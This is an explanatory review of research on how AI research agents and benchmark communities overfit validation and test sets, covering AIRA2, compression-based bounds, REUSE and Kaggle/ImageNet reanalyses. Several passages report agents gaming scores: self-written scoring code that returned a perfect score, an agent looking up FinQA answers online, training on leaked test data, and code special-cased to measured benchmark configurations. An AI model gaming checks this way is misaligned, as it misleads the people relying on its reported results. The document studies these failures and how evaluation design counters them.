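### What an agent loses by trusting its validation score

An agent ends a run with many candidate programs but can submit only one. Toledo and colleagues (2025) estimated how much it loses by submitting the one with the best validation score, comparing it with an oracle that submits the one with the best test score. According to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, the oracle raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points.

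No selection rule could recover all of that, because the oracle chooses by the same test score that decides the medal, so part of its advantage is luck. With 100 equally good models and 1,000 test examples, as in the earlier calculation, an oracle would appear to gain 3.2 points.

Some of the loss arises because, in many systems, the agent writes its own validation code and reports the result. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give an example from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, with ties as a third outcome. The agent's program stored the correct outcomes as text but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. A search that selects on this score will keep the program as its best candidate indefinitely.

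### Taking the scoring away from the agent

AIRA2 uses a procedure called Hidden Consistent Evaluation, which randomly divides the labelled data before the search into 80% for training, 10% for the search split and 10% for the selection split. Every candidate and every repetition uses the same division, and agents see only the training labels. When an agent submits a program, the system runs it in a separate container and returns only its score on the search split. After the search, the system uses the selection split to choose the final submission. Neither the search nor this choice uses the competition's test set.

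Holding back 20% of the data puts the system at a disadvantage, because the submitted program never trains on that portion, while competing systems could use all the data.

With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the language model and eight GPUs, AIRA2 reached an average percentile rank of 81.5 after 24 hours and 83.1 after 72 hours. With the older Gemini 3.0 Pro, it reached 71.8 and 76.0. The best competing system, CobraAgent, reached 72.7 after 24 hours, but the comparison is uneven because CobraAgent had only one GPU. CobraAgent also had a higher medal rate than AIRA2 (78.9% against 72.2%). AIRA2's improvement between 24 and 72 hours matters more here, because Toledo and colleagues had found that longer runs eventually made results worse.

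Hambardzumyan and colleagues then removed or reduced one component at a time, using Gemini 3.0 Pro throughout. The table gives average percentile ranks, with standard errors of about 3.4 to 4.3 points.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Four GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Single model calls instead of interactive agents | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
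| Independent attempts instead of evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Self-reported scores instead of hidden evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

By these figures, using self-reported scores lowered the average by 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. At 24 hours, the self-reporting version and the one-GPU version had the same average. Over the next two days, the one-GPU version gained 6.7 points because its slow search had more time, while the self-reporting version gained nothing because its search followed an unreliable score.

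Between 24 and 72 hours, the self-reporting version lost only half a point, and its medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. These figures show that it stopped improving, but they are too noisy to support the claim by Hambardzumyan and colleagues that it got worse over time.

### Noise or memorised data

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the overfitting in earlier reports came from noisy evaluation rather than memorised validation data. They observed that the full system's test results kept improving even when they chose the final program by its score on the search split, which the search had been optimising for days. They also found that choosing on the untouched selection split instead made little difference. Heavy overfitting to the search split should have shown up in both results. The full system's choice fell about 4 percentile points short of an oracle's at 24 hours, and slightly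 less at 72.

Consistent evaluation reduces noise in comparisons between candidates because it scores them all on the same examples. With separate sets, a search will often prefer a program because its examples were easier. For example, if two classifiers are each about 80% accurate and each is scored on its own random set of 1,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points. If both are scored on the same 1,000 examples, only the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If there are 40 of those, the standard error falls to 0.6 points.

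The two observations are good evidence that AIRA2 overfitted little, but weaker evidence about why earlier systems did badly. The self-reporting version differs from the full system in several ways at once, since its agents can see the validation labels, choose their own validation splits and write their own scoring code. An agent that can see the labels may train on them, on purpose or through a coding error. That would be closer to memorisation than to noise, and could produce the same stagnation.

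Two more versions of the experiment would help separate the causes. One would fix the split but leave the labels visible, and the other would hide the labels but draw a new split for each candidate. If only the second stagnated, noise would be the better explanation.

An agent can also overfit somewhat while its test score rises, if its score on the search split rises faster. Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't rule out that real overfitting will become a problem when agents have more compute.

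### Shortcuts outside the hidden data

Hiding the labels doesn't help if the agent can find them elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research, where it beat the best published result on 11. They then read the code of every solution and found problems in five of the 11.

In the worst case, on a financial question-answering task called FinQA, the agent downloaded the original dataset and built a table matching each question to its answer. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78. On another task, all three runs that beat the published record had trained on public data that included the benchmark's test examples. The successes that didn't rely on leaked test data were mostly on tasks where the agent had to train a model from scratch, such as predicting the properties of molecules.

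These are scoring exploits. The FinQA case would not show up as a gap between validation and test scores, because a table with the answers to both sets scores perfectly on both.

### Gaps in other studies of agents

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, provide evidence on noise without hiding any labels. They gave agents one GPU for 24 hours and the open model GLM 5.2, then compared each agent's choice with an oracle's. When the agent made a series of attempts, each with no knowledge of the others, the attempt with the best self-reported validation score fell 6.8 percentile points short of the oracle's choice. When one agent worked in a single session for the full 24 hours, the shortfall was 1.9 points.

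The long session had the smaller shortfall, which suggests that repeated adaptation to the same validation data was not the main cause. In independent attempts, the agent can't use scores from other attempts, but it writes new validation code each time, so the scores may not be comparable. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the long session did better because it kept using the same validation code, which fits the explanation from AIRA2. However, independent attempts may also vary more in quality, so an oracle would have more to gain by choosing among them.

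They also tested three agents at once, on a smaller set of 14 competitions.

| Set-up | Agents' choice | Oracle's choice | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| Three separate agents | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
| Three agents that exchange messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

The three communicating agents' best program was about as good as the single agent's, but they often failed to select it. Extra candidates help little if the validation score doesn't identify the best one.

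Brilliantov and colleagues caution that some of their confidence intervals are too wide for strong claims about the size of an effect. The interval for the communicating agents' choice runs from 53.5 to 64.1, and the interval for the single agent's choice runs from 62.5 to 70.0. They are more confident in their claims that one method is no worse than another. Better precision takes a lot of compute. Three 24-hour runs on each of MLE-bench's 75 competitions take 5,400 GPU-hours, even with a single GPU per run.

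Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured the validation-test gap directly in *FML-bench*, a benchmark of 18 research tasks, such as making a classifier more robust or protecting the privacy of its training data. Six agents each had 100 steps to improve an existing method, with three runs per task. All six used the same language model and code editor, and saw only validation scores. The program with the best validation score was then tested once.

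To compare tasks, Zou and colleagues divide each improvement by the distance between the best and worst possible scores, so an improvement of 0.1 in accuracy means ten percentage points. Across agents, the average gap between the validation and test improvements ranged from 0.025 to 0.045, and the average test improvement from 0.132 to 0.193. The gap was therefore between about an eighth and a third of the test improvement, so most of the average gain evidently carried over to the test data.

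The gap doesn't measure how much the agents overfitted, because Zou and colleagues use its absolute value. A program that does 3 points worse on the test than in validation counts the same as one that does 3 points better, so chance alone produces a positive average. If the validation and test improvements differed only by normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, the average absolute gap would be about 0.032, which is within the range they report.

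Their results also give little reason to think that a simple search overfits more. An agent that kept only changes that raised the validation score had an average test improvement of 0.192 and a gap of 0.033. The best agent, which used a much more elaborate tree search, had an average test improvement of 0.193 and a gap of 0.025.

### How many independent units the score contains

AIRA2 could search for three days without much overfitting partly because its scores usually average over many examples. A search that averages over only a few units is much more prone to overfitting. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) had to choose a method based on nine units.

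They studied computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Running a full benchmark is slow, so they looked for a way to choose a small subset of tasks on which each agent would get nearly the same score as on the whole benchmark. For OSWorld, which has 295 usable tasks, they had results from nine agents. They left out one agent at a time, chose the tasks using the other eight, and measured the difference between the left-out agent's subset score and its full score. They settled on their selection method after "multiple iterations" of this test.

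The independent units in this test are the nine agents, not the 295 tasks, because each agent contributes one error to the average. With 50 tasks, the chosen method's average error was 2.2 points, compared with 4.0 for a random selection balanced by difficulty. Its error was 4.4 points with 49 tasks and 4.2 with 51. One task more or less should hardly matter, so most of this variation is probably noise. Aggarwal and colleagues chose 50 because it was the smallest subset size that ranked the agents reliably both at that size and at the two neighbouring sizes, not because its error was low. Even so, the result at 50 tasks is weak evidence that the method nearly halves the error of random selection.

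A search could quickly exploit such noise. Suppose that 30 selection methods all have a true average error of 4 points, and that individual errors are independent and normally distributed around zero. If each method is tested on nine agents, its measured average error has a standard error of about 1 point. The best of the 30 will then appear to have an error of about 2.1 points, but its error on new agents will still average 4 points. With 5,000 agents, the best would appear to have an error of about 3.9 points.

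In general, if a score averages over $u$ independent units, and results vary between units with a standard deviation of $s$, the luck of the best of $k$ equally good candidates is roughly

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln k}{u}}.$$

The number of units therefore matters much more than the number of candidates. Increasing the candidates from 30 to 900 doubles the logarithm and raises the inflation by about 40%, while cutting the units from 5,000 to nine raises it more than twentyfold.

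The same calculation helps to explain AIRA2's results. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent on one GPU can test between one and 20 candidates a day on demanding tasks, so eight GPUs could test up to about 480 in three days. If a competition has 50,000 labelled examples, the search split has 5,000. If all 480 programs had a true accuracy of 80%, luck would raise the best score by about 1.7 percentage points, or less if the programs fail on the same examples. An agent that adapts to earlier scores could inflate the best score further, as the voting attack shows, but AIRA2's agents never see the hidden labels or which examples a program got wrong.

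A dataset can have far more rows than independent units. If the aim is to diagnose new patients, 10,000 image patches from 12 patients may behave more like 12 units than 10,000. A random split would put patches from the same patient on both sides, so a program could score well by recognising the patient.

Within a competition, AIRA2 chooses between programs by their scores on many examples, but a developer who chooses between agent designs by their average score on MLE-bench-30 has only 30 competitions to go on. Repeating each run reduces the noise from the agent's randomness but doesn't add competitions. A developer who tries dozens of designs and keeps the best may therefore overfit to those 30 competitions, even if the agent doesn't overfit to the data within any of them.

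## Experiments that limit what a search learns from the held-out set

AIRA2's agents searched for three days without much overfitting, although worst-case theory allows a great deal. This may be because very little information about the held-out examples reaches the final program. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this idea in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* by restricting that information and checking whether the search still worked. They wanted to explain why ImageNet and Kaggle competitions have stayed informative despite heavy reuse.

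### Why a short message carries little overfitting

Suppose that the final model depends on the held-out set only through a message, and that there are $M$ possible messages. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model's score on $n$ held-out examples then differs from its true score by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the earlier bound for models fixed in advance, with the number of messages in place of the number of models. Once the training data and random seeds are fixed, each message leads to one model. Someone could in principle list all $M$ models before looking at the held-out set, so at worst the search picks the model on that list whose held-out score most overstates its true performance.

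A 20-bit message selects one of about a million models, so for 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is 4.2 points. Passing on the results of 5,000 coin flips would take 5,000 bits. If the French tutor can leave her successor only a ten-word note, she can recommend weekly dictation and perhaps give away an answer or two, but not the answers to 200 questions.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) had already applied this argument to ImageNet. A modern neural network has millions of weights, and a message listing them all would make the bound useless. But anyone with the training data can regenerate an equally good network from a recipe, so only the recipe's length has to count. That length depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert referee who fell asleep when the test set was created, and who knows everything discovered up to then and nothing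 since. The recipe can simply name momentum, an older optimisation technique, but it has to spell out batch normalisation, which takes about 100 bits, because researchers may have adopted that later technique partly for its results on this test set.

By their count, the recipe for ResNet-152, an image classifier, takes between 426 and 1,032 bits to describe. The lower figure assumes that the methods of AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, were not influenced by the test set. ResNet-152 fails to include the right label among its five best guesses for 4.49% of the 50,000 test images, and the bound puts its true error rate below 7.4% with the lower count and below 9.5% with the higher one. The bound allows for a lot of overfitting but rules out the worst case, in which the test score would mean almost nothing.

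Unlike a human referee, who cannot forget a decade of research, a language model agent starts each run with no memory of earlier runs. This allowed Bertran and colleagues to test the argument experimentally.

### Reproducing a result from a few tokens

The first experiment used three kinds of agent, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus:

1. An explorer edits training code, trains a model and receives its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds. It never sees the validation examples.
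2. For each new record that the explorer sets, a compressor reads the logs and code and writes a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.
3. A reproducer gets this prompt and the training data, and trains a model. It has no validation scores and none of the explorer's code or logs, and it may not search over settings.

A reproduction succeeds if the explorer's validation score is no more than 5% better than the reproducer's, in relative terms.

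| Dataset | Task | Validation examples | Records reproduced from 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Predict from census data whether income exceeds $50,000 | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Gene-Expr | Classify synthetic gene-expression data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | Classify sentences as positive or negative | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sort images into 10 classes | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| ImageNet-1K | Sort images into 1,000 classes | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
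| CIFAR-100 | Remove noise from images (diffusion) | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| HH-RLHF | Predict which of two answers people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | Model text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

The reproducers matched 38 of the 41 records (92.7%). Prompts of 64 tokens gave the same counts on every dataset. The explorers' scores on a sealed test set stayed close to their validation scores throughout.

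Bertran and colleagues tried even shorter prompts for one language-modelling run, in which the explorer had settled on about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. Five reproducers worked from each prompt. Their results held up at 16 tokens but became much worse at 8, when the prompt had no room for the batch size and two details of the network's design. This was one run on one dataset, so 16 tokens may not be enough elsewhere.

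The 5% criterion is lenient. With an empty prompt, reproducers reached 91.1% accuracy on SST-2 and 79.2% on Folktables. The final models in the second experiment, described below, scored 94.3% and 81.9% on validation data, less than 4% better in relative terms, so a reproducer with no instructions would have met the criterion. Gene-Expr is a better test, because an empty prompt gave 61.8% there, compared with a final score of 74.9%.

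The formal guarantee for this experiment is also weak. A prompt of up to $B$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ allows at most $V^{B+1}$ messages. With a vocabulary of 100,000, 32 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the bound is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues point out that this bound treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although the compressor writes in a narrow technical shorthand. Weighting messages by their probability under a language model would tighten the bound, but even at five bits per token it would be about 11 points. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model, so the conclusion that the explorer's model didn't overfit is inferred from the close match between the two.

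### One bit of feedback per model

In the second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. Unlike the original Ladder, this version of the Ladder reveals no scores and accepts any improvement, however small, so it needs a limit on the number of improvements. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 models and stopped the search after seven improvements.

A thought experiment from Nakkiran and Błasiok helps to explain why rejections reveal so little. A scientist who pretended that each of her hypotheses had failed could write down the whole sequence before testing any of them. Only a success would take her off that list. The explorer's message from the validation set therefore consists of the positions of its successes. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the $j$-th improvement has at most $\binom{49}{j-1}$ possible histories. With 5,000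 examples and a 5% chance of failure split equally among the seven improvements, the bound is

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2\binom{49}{j-1}\cdot 7/0.05\big)}{2\cdot 5000}}.$$

| Improvement | Possible histories | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

Exact scores would allow far more histories, because each score on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 values. For 50 such scores, the same counting argument gives a bound of about 21 points.

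Bertran and colleagues ran each task three times with exact scores and three times with one-bit feedback. On all eight datasets, the one-bit explorers did as well on the sealed test set as those given exact scores, or slightly better. For the five classification tasks, the researchers also calculated a tighter version of the bound, which accounts for accuracy varying less from sample to sample when it is far from 50%. Its margins ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points, while validation and sealed scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. The margins were narrow enough to show that the best models were truly better than the early ones.

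Bertran and colleagues conclude that most of the useful information in a validation score is coarse, because agents choose between strategies whose performance differs widely. One-bit feedback may also be enough because an explorer with 50,000 labelled training images can set some aside and compute exact scores on those. This doesn't affect the bound, which limits only what the explorer learns from the validation set. One-bit feedback might hurt performance more where training data are too scarce to split.

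### Testing whether each improvement is real

The one-bit bound limits the error in each record holder's score, but two successive records may differ by less than that error. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, a method that accepts a candidate only if there is strong evidence that it beats the current system. The search learns which candidate, if any, REUSE accepted, and receives no scores from the evaluation set.

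REUSE looks at the examples that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. If the candidate is no better, it should win at most half of these on average, so a large enough majority is evidence of a real improvement. The required majority depends on how many histories could have led to the comparison. With $K$ candidates per round, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories before round $t$ that contain $p$ acceptances. REUSE divides a total error probability $\alpha$ among all of them, giving each comparison

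$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

With eight candidates and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is about 0.0016 in the first round and about $4\times10^{-16}$ in round 100 after three acceptances. Early improvements can therefore pass with moderate evidence, but late ones must be large.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on classifying forest cover. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds. All methods could use scores on a separate development set. The table gives results over 30 runs for an evaluation set of 2,000 examples. The team estimated true improvement on 50,000 other examples.

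| Rule for accepting a change | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in all runs | True improvement | Overstatement on the evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Error budget split equally over all 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

Nearly a fifth of the changes accepted by score alone brought no real improvement, but these false acceptances evidently did little damage here, since the final models were as good as those from REUSE. The main benefit of REUSE was a reliable record of which changes had helped. Splitting the error budget equally also prevented false acceptances, but it made the test too strict for such a small evaluation set. With 10,000 examples, equal splitting reached 6.90 points and REUSE reached 7.19. The experiment covers one dataset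 and one small proposer, so it can't show how often false acceptances do harm elsewhere.

Some developers give the search more than a yes-or-no answer. In *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), one agent improves another's harness for fixing software bugs. After each round, it reads a summary of results on 50 validation tasks. The summary lists the validation accuracy and which tasks the last edit fixed or broke, but not what the tasks contain. With so few tasks, the description-length bound is 19 points even for a single harness fixed in advance. If the summaries revealed every pass and fail over six rounds, they would carry 300 bits and the bound would exceed 100 points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that validation accuracy can overstate test accuracy, and they report results on 108 separate tasks. The best harness solved 42.3% of them, compared with 39.2% for the strongest competing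 method.

### Making agents overfit on purpose

If short prompts can't convey much overfitted information, a reproducer should fail to match an explorer that has overfitted. Bertran and colleagues tested this by giving explorers direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise only the validation score. For some tasks they also added wrong labels or shrank the validation set, from 5,000 images to 200 in the case of CIFAR-10. The explorers then trained on the validation data.

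At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation metric was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the sealed test metric. Reproducers working from 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at each of these 38, so failure to reproduce detected overfitting with 100% sensitivity. It also gave a false positive at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, for a specificity of 91%.

This case was easy to detect because training on validation examples requires access to them, which the reproducers did not have. The thresholds also do not catch the few points of inflation that an ordinary search produces by keeping the best of many candidates. A model with 85% accuracy on the sealed test set would count as overfitted only if its validation accuracy exceeded 93.5%.

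False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where such blatant exploitation is presumably rarer. If it affected 10 of 1,000 checkpoints, a test with these error rates would flag those 10 and about 93 unaffected ones. A reproduction can also fail because the prompt leaves out an important detail. Bertran and colleagues give this explanation for the three failures in their main experiment, where they found no overfitting.

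Unlike a sealed test set, the test needs no new labelled data, because it compares two scores on the same validation set. It could therefore be useful where fresh examples are unavailable. A failed reproduction would then be a reason to inspect the explorer's code.

### What a short prompt can still hide

Arora and Zhang's referee knows nothing discovered after the test set was created, but Claude was trained on text about many methods that became popular because they did well on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Bertran and colleagues split the standard evaluation images in half to make their validation and sealed sets. If the field had overfitted to those images over the years, the scores on both halves would be too high, and the gap between them would not show the overfitting.

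A related risk is that the model memorised validation data before the experiment. Bertran and colleagues argue against this, noting that explorers improved gradually and that very short prompts failed. Both observations make it less likely that Claude already knew the best solution, but Claude could still have a general preference for methods that suit these benchmarks. The synthetic Gene-Expr data avoid most of this problem, and Bertran and colleagues suggest using data collected after the model's training cutoff.

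Using Claude Opus in every role also limits the result. The compressor and the reproducer share the same background knowledge, so the reproducer can interpret shorthand that a different model might misread. Other explorers might also find strategies that are harder to summarise. The experiments therefore show only that one model's strategies can be described briefly to another copy of that model.

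Like Thresholdout's guarantee, the bound doesn't cover target mismatch. A short recipe can perform equally well on both halves of a dataset but still fail on photographs from a different camera.

A short description also doesn't rule out a scoring exploit. AIRA2's agent looked up the FinQA answers online, and an instruction to do that fits easily into 32 tokens. A reproducer with internet access could follow it and get the same perfect score.

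*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) gives examples of short, benchmark-specific tricks in ordinary searches. Three leading language models rewrote programs for graphics processors to make them faster. The search measured speed on a few configurations, such as particular input sizes, and kept any program that raised the score. Of 53 programs that ran at least 5% faster on these configurations, 16 showed no comparable gain on one withheld from the search. Nine of the 16 were tuned to the measured configurations at the expense of others. For two, the withheld configuration left no room for improvement. In one case, the model added a fast path for polynomials of degree 2, the only degree that the search measured. The new program was 8.1 times as fast as the original at degree 2 but slightly slower at degree 3.

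"Add a fast path for degree 2" is a short message, so a fresh agent could probably use it to reproduce the gain on the measured configurations. This is consistent with the description-length bound because $n$ here is the number of configurations, and the bound is loose when $n$ is small. Gallego calculates that with three configurations and ten one-bit answers, the bound allows an error larger than the entire range of the score, and that limiting the error to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. His searches returned detailed measurements rather than single bits, but he also proves that one-bit comparisons are enough to inflate a score if programs can recognise which test case they are running on.

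Three of the task descriptions also disclosed the withheld configuration by mistake. Some models wrote special code for it, and their programs passed the final test. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the searches, the special code disappeared. For one task and model, speed on the withheld configuration fell from 2.31 times the original program's to 0.68 times. Keeping the configuration secret may not be enough, because a model can guess one that belongs to a short public list, such as the standard sizes of a cryptographic hash. Gallego therefore recommends withholding cases that a model can neither look up nor guess, such as an unusual distribution of input data.

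## What years of benchmark reuse show

Research communities also run outer loops. For most of a decade, image-recognition researchers scored new designs on the same public test images, published the best ones and built on those. They had unrestricted access to the images, and the worst-case bounds allowed for a lot of overfitting. In 2019, two teams with some members in common measured how much had occurred.

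### New test sets for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew images from the same larger collection as the original dataset, and two of the researchers labelled them under the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out those that showed the right object. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The team then tested existing models on them, including some that predate modern neural networks.

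| Benchmark and model | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

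Every model did worse, but the ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet, the original leader came third, the model in fourth place moved to first, and ResNet-152 stayed in 21st place. A straight line predicts the new scores well from the old ones:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7, \qquad \text{ImageNet: } \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2.$$

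A drop can come from chance in sampling the new images, from overfitting to the old ones, or from a difference between the two sources. Chance accounts for only about one point at these sample sizes. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared earlier models with later ones, which researchers had designed after many more rounds of testing on the old images. If the later models owed their lead to overfitting, that lead would shrink on new images. But both lines have slopes above 1, so each point gained on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones.

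This argument can't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's score on new data by about the same amount. Doing so would require a second random sample from the original source, which Recht and colleagues could not find for either benchmark. There is some further evidence from MNIST. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* reports that Yadav and Bottou released a new MNIST test set in 2019 and observed no overfitting.

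### Why the new images were harder

Recht and colleagues suspected that small differences in how people selected the images caused the drop. For each ImageNet candidate, they recorded its selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. They then built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
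|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random among those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule moved the average score by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest networks designed after AlexNet. The original images had an average frequency of 0.71, so the first new set should have been slightly easier than the original. Noise in the frequencies may be one reason it wasn't. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so some photographs would have received a high frequency by luck, and a set chosen for its measured frequencies could then be harder than those frequencies suggest.

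A simple model from the same study explains why the ranking could survive such a change. Suppose that the difficulty $\tau$ of an image is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A classifier with skill $s$ labels the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its average accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

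If a new test set has a higher $\mu$ and the same spread, every classifier's value inside the brackets falls by the same amount and their order doesn't change. The published scores fit this well. For the ImageNet classifiers that Recht and colleagues list in their main results, whose original accuracies range from 35% to 83%, the value falls by 0.31 to 0.36. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, it falls by 0.42 to 0.47. The model also explains the steep slope on CIFAR-10, because the same fall lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points when accuracy is close to 100%. The best classifiers' smaller drops in accuracy therefore don't show that they cope better with unfamiliar images.

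The drops seem to come mostly from target mismatch. People following the same instructions produced a test on which models scored about 11 points lower, so a score of 78.3% on ImageNet measures performance on one particular collection of photographs.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's competitions make it possible to remove this difference between sources. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, which supplies the scores contestants see during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. Contestants submit predictions for all the test examples, which they receive without labels, so they shouldn't know which part an example belongs to.

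*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Its most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. Of those, these four had the most submissions:

| Competition | Submissions | Public test examples | Private test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
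| Predicting voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 |
| Allstate insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 |
| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 |
| Cdiscount product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 |

In all four competitions, public and private accuracy rose together. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the largest gaps between the two were about one percentage point. The top Allstate submissions did slightly worse on the private examples, while the top speech recognition submissions did slightly better.

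The speech recognition result is the most striking because contestants made more than seven submissions for every public example. With that many scores on yes-or-no labels, the voting attack could combine random guesses to reach more than 98% public accuracy. This comparison exaggerates the danger, since the task had more than two classes and the submissions came from many separate teams. Still, if ordinary practice resembled the attack even slightly, a competition like this should have shown it.

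Roelofs and colleagues also looked for effects too small to see on a plot. For each submission, they calculated how often a random division of the test set would produce a difference between public and private scores at least as large as the real one. Unusually large differences were more common than chance predicts. They were most common among the top 10% and least common among teams' first submissions, as mild overfitting would produce. But the calculation treats submissions as independent, although many used the same software libraries. With test sets this large, it also flags differences too small to matter in practice.

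In most of the 34 accuracy competitions, the average public score was within two points of the average private score. Five had larger gaps. In one of these, the public and private data differed systematically because of how they were split. Three had a public or private test set of only 90 to 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people, so it had few independent examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, but say that a reliable recommendation needs broader evidence.

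The other 86 competitions used different measures, for which only overall scores were available, and their plots looked similar. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that public and private scores usually move in parallel. One exception is a brain tumour competition whose public and private scores were on entirely different scales.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

Recht and colleagues offered two explanations for the absence of overfitting. One is that researchers may in effect follow the Ladder, paying attention only to clear improvements on the previous best. The other is that the models they can produce may be too similar for any of them to fit the chance features of the test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, by Mania and colleagues, tests the second explanation.

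"Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse" (Mania et al., 2019) measured how often each pair of 66 ImageNet classifiers agreed, counting an image as agreement if both models got it right or both got it wrong. If errors were independent, two models with accuracies $a$ and $b$ would agree on a share $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ of the images. That predicts average agreement of 62%, but the measured average was 85%. All 66 models classified 27.8% of the images correctly, and all of them failed on 4.7%.

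When models make mistakes on the same examples, a test set that happens to contain many easy images raises all their scores, so it doesn't favour one model over another. At the accuracies and agreement that Mania and colleagues report, the errors of two models have a correlation of about 0.59. If every pair in a group of equally good models has correlation $\rho$, the inflation from picking the highest scorer is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is 0.64 here. Picking the best of 100 such models on 1,000 examples would then inflate the score by about 2.0 points, compared with 3.2 when errors were independent.

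Similarity between models also weakens the voting attack, which starts from lists of guesses whose errors are independent. When models fail on the same images, voting corrects fewer of their errors.

Mania and colleagues turned the idea into a bound. Without using similarity, they calculate that 50,000 test images are enough to measure 257,397 models to within one point, provided the models are fixed in advance. Using the measured agreement between models raises this number about fourfold. For the same number of models, this makes the error bound only about 4% tighter, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of models. Raising the number to about 100 million requires the further assumption that models err independently on every image that isn't easy for all of them. The ImageNet models don't satisfy this assumption exactly, though Mania and colleagues expect the real structure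 to be even more favourable.

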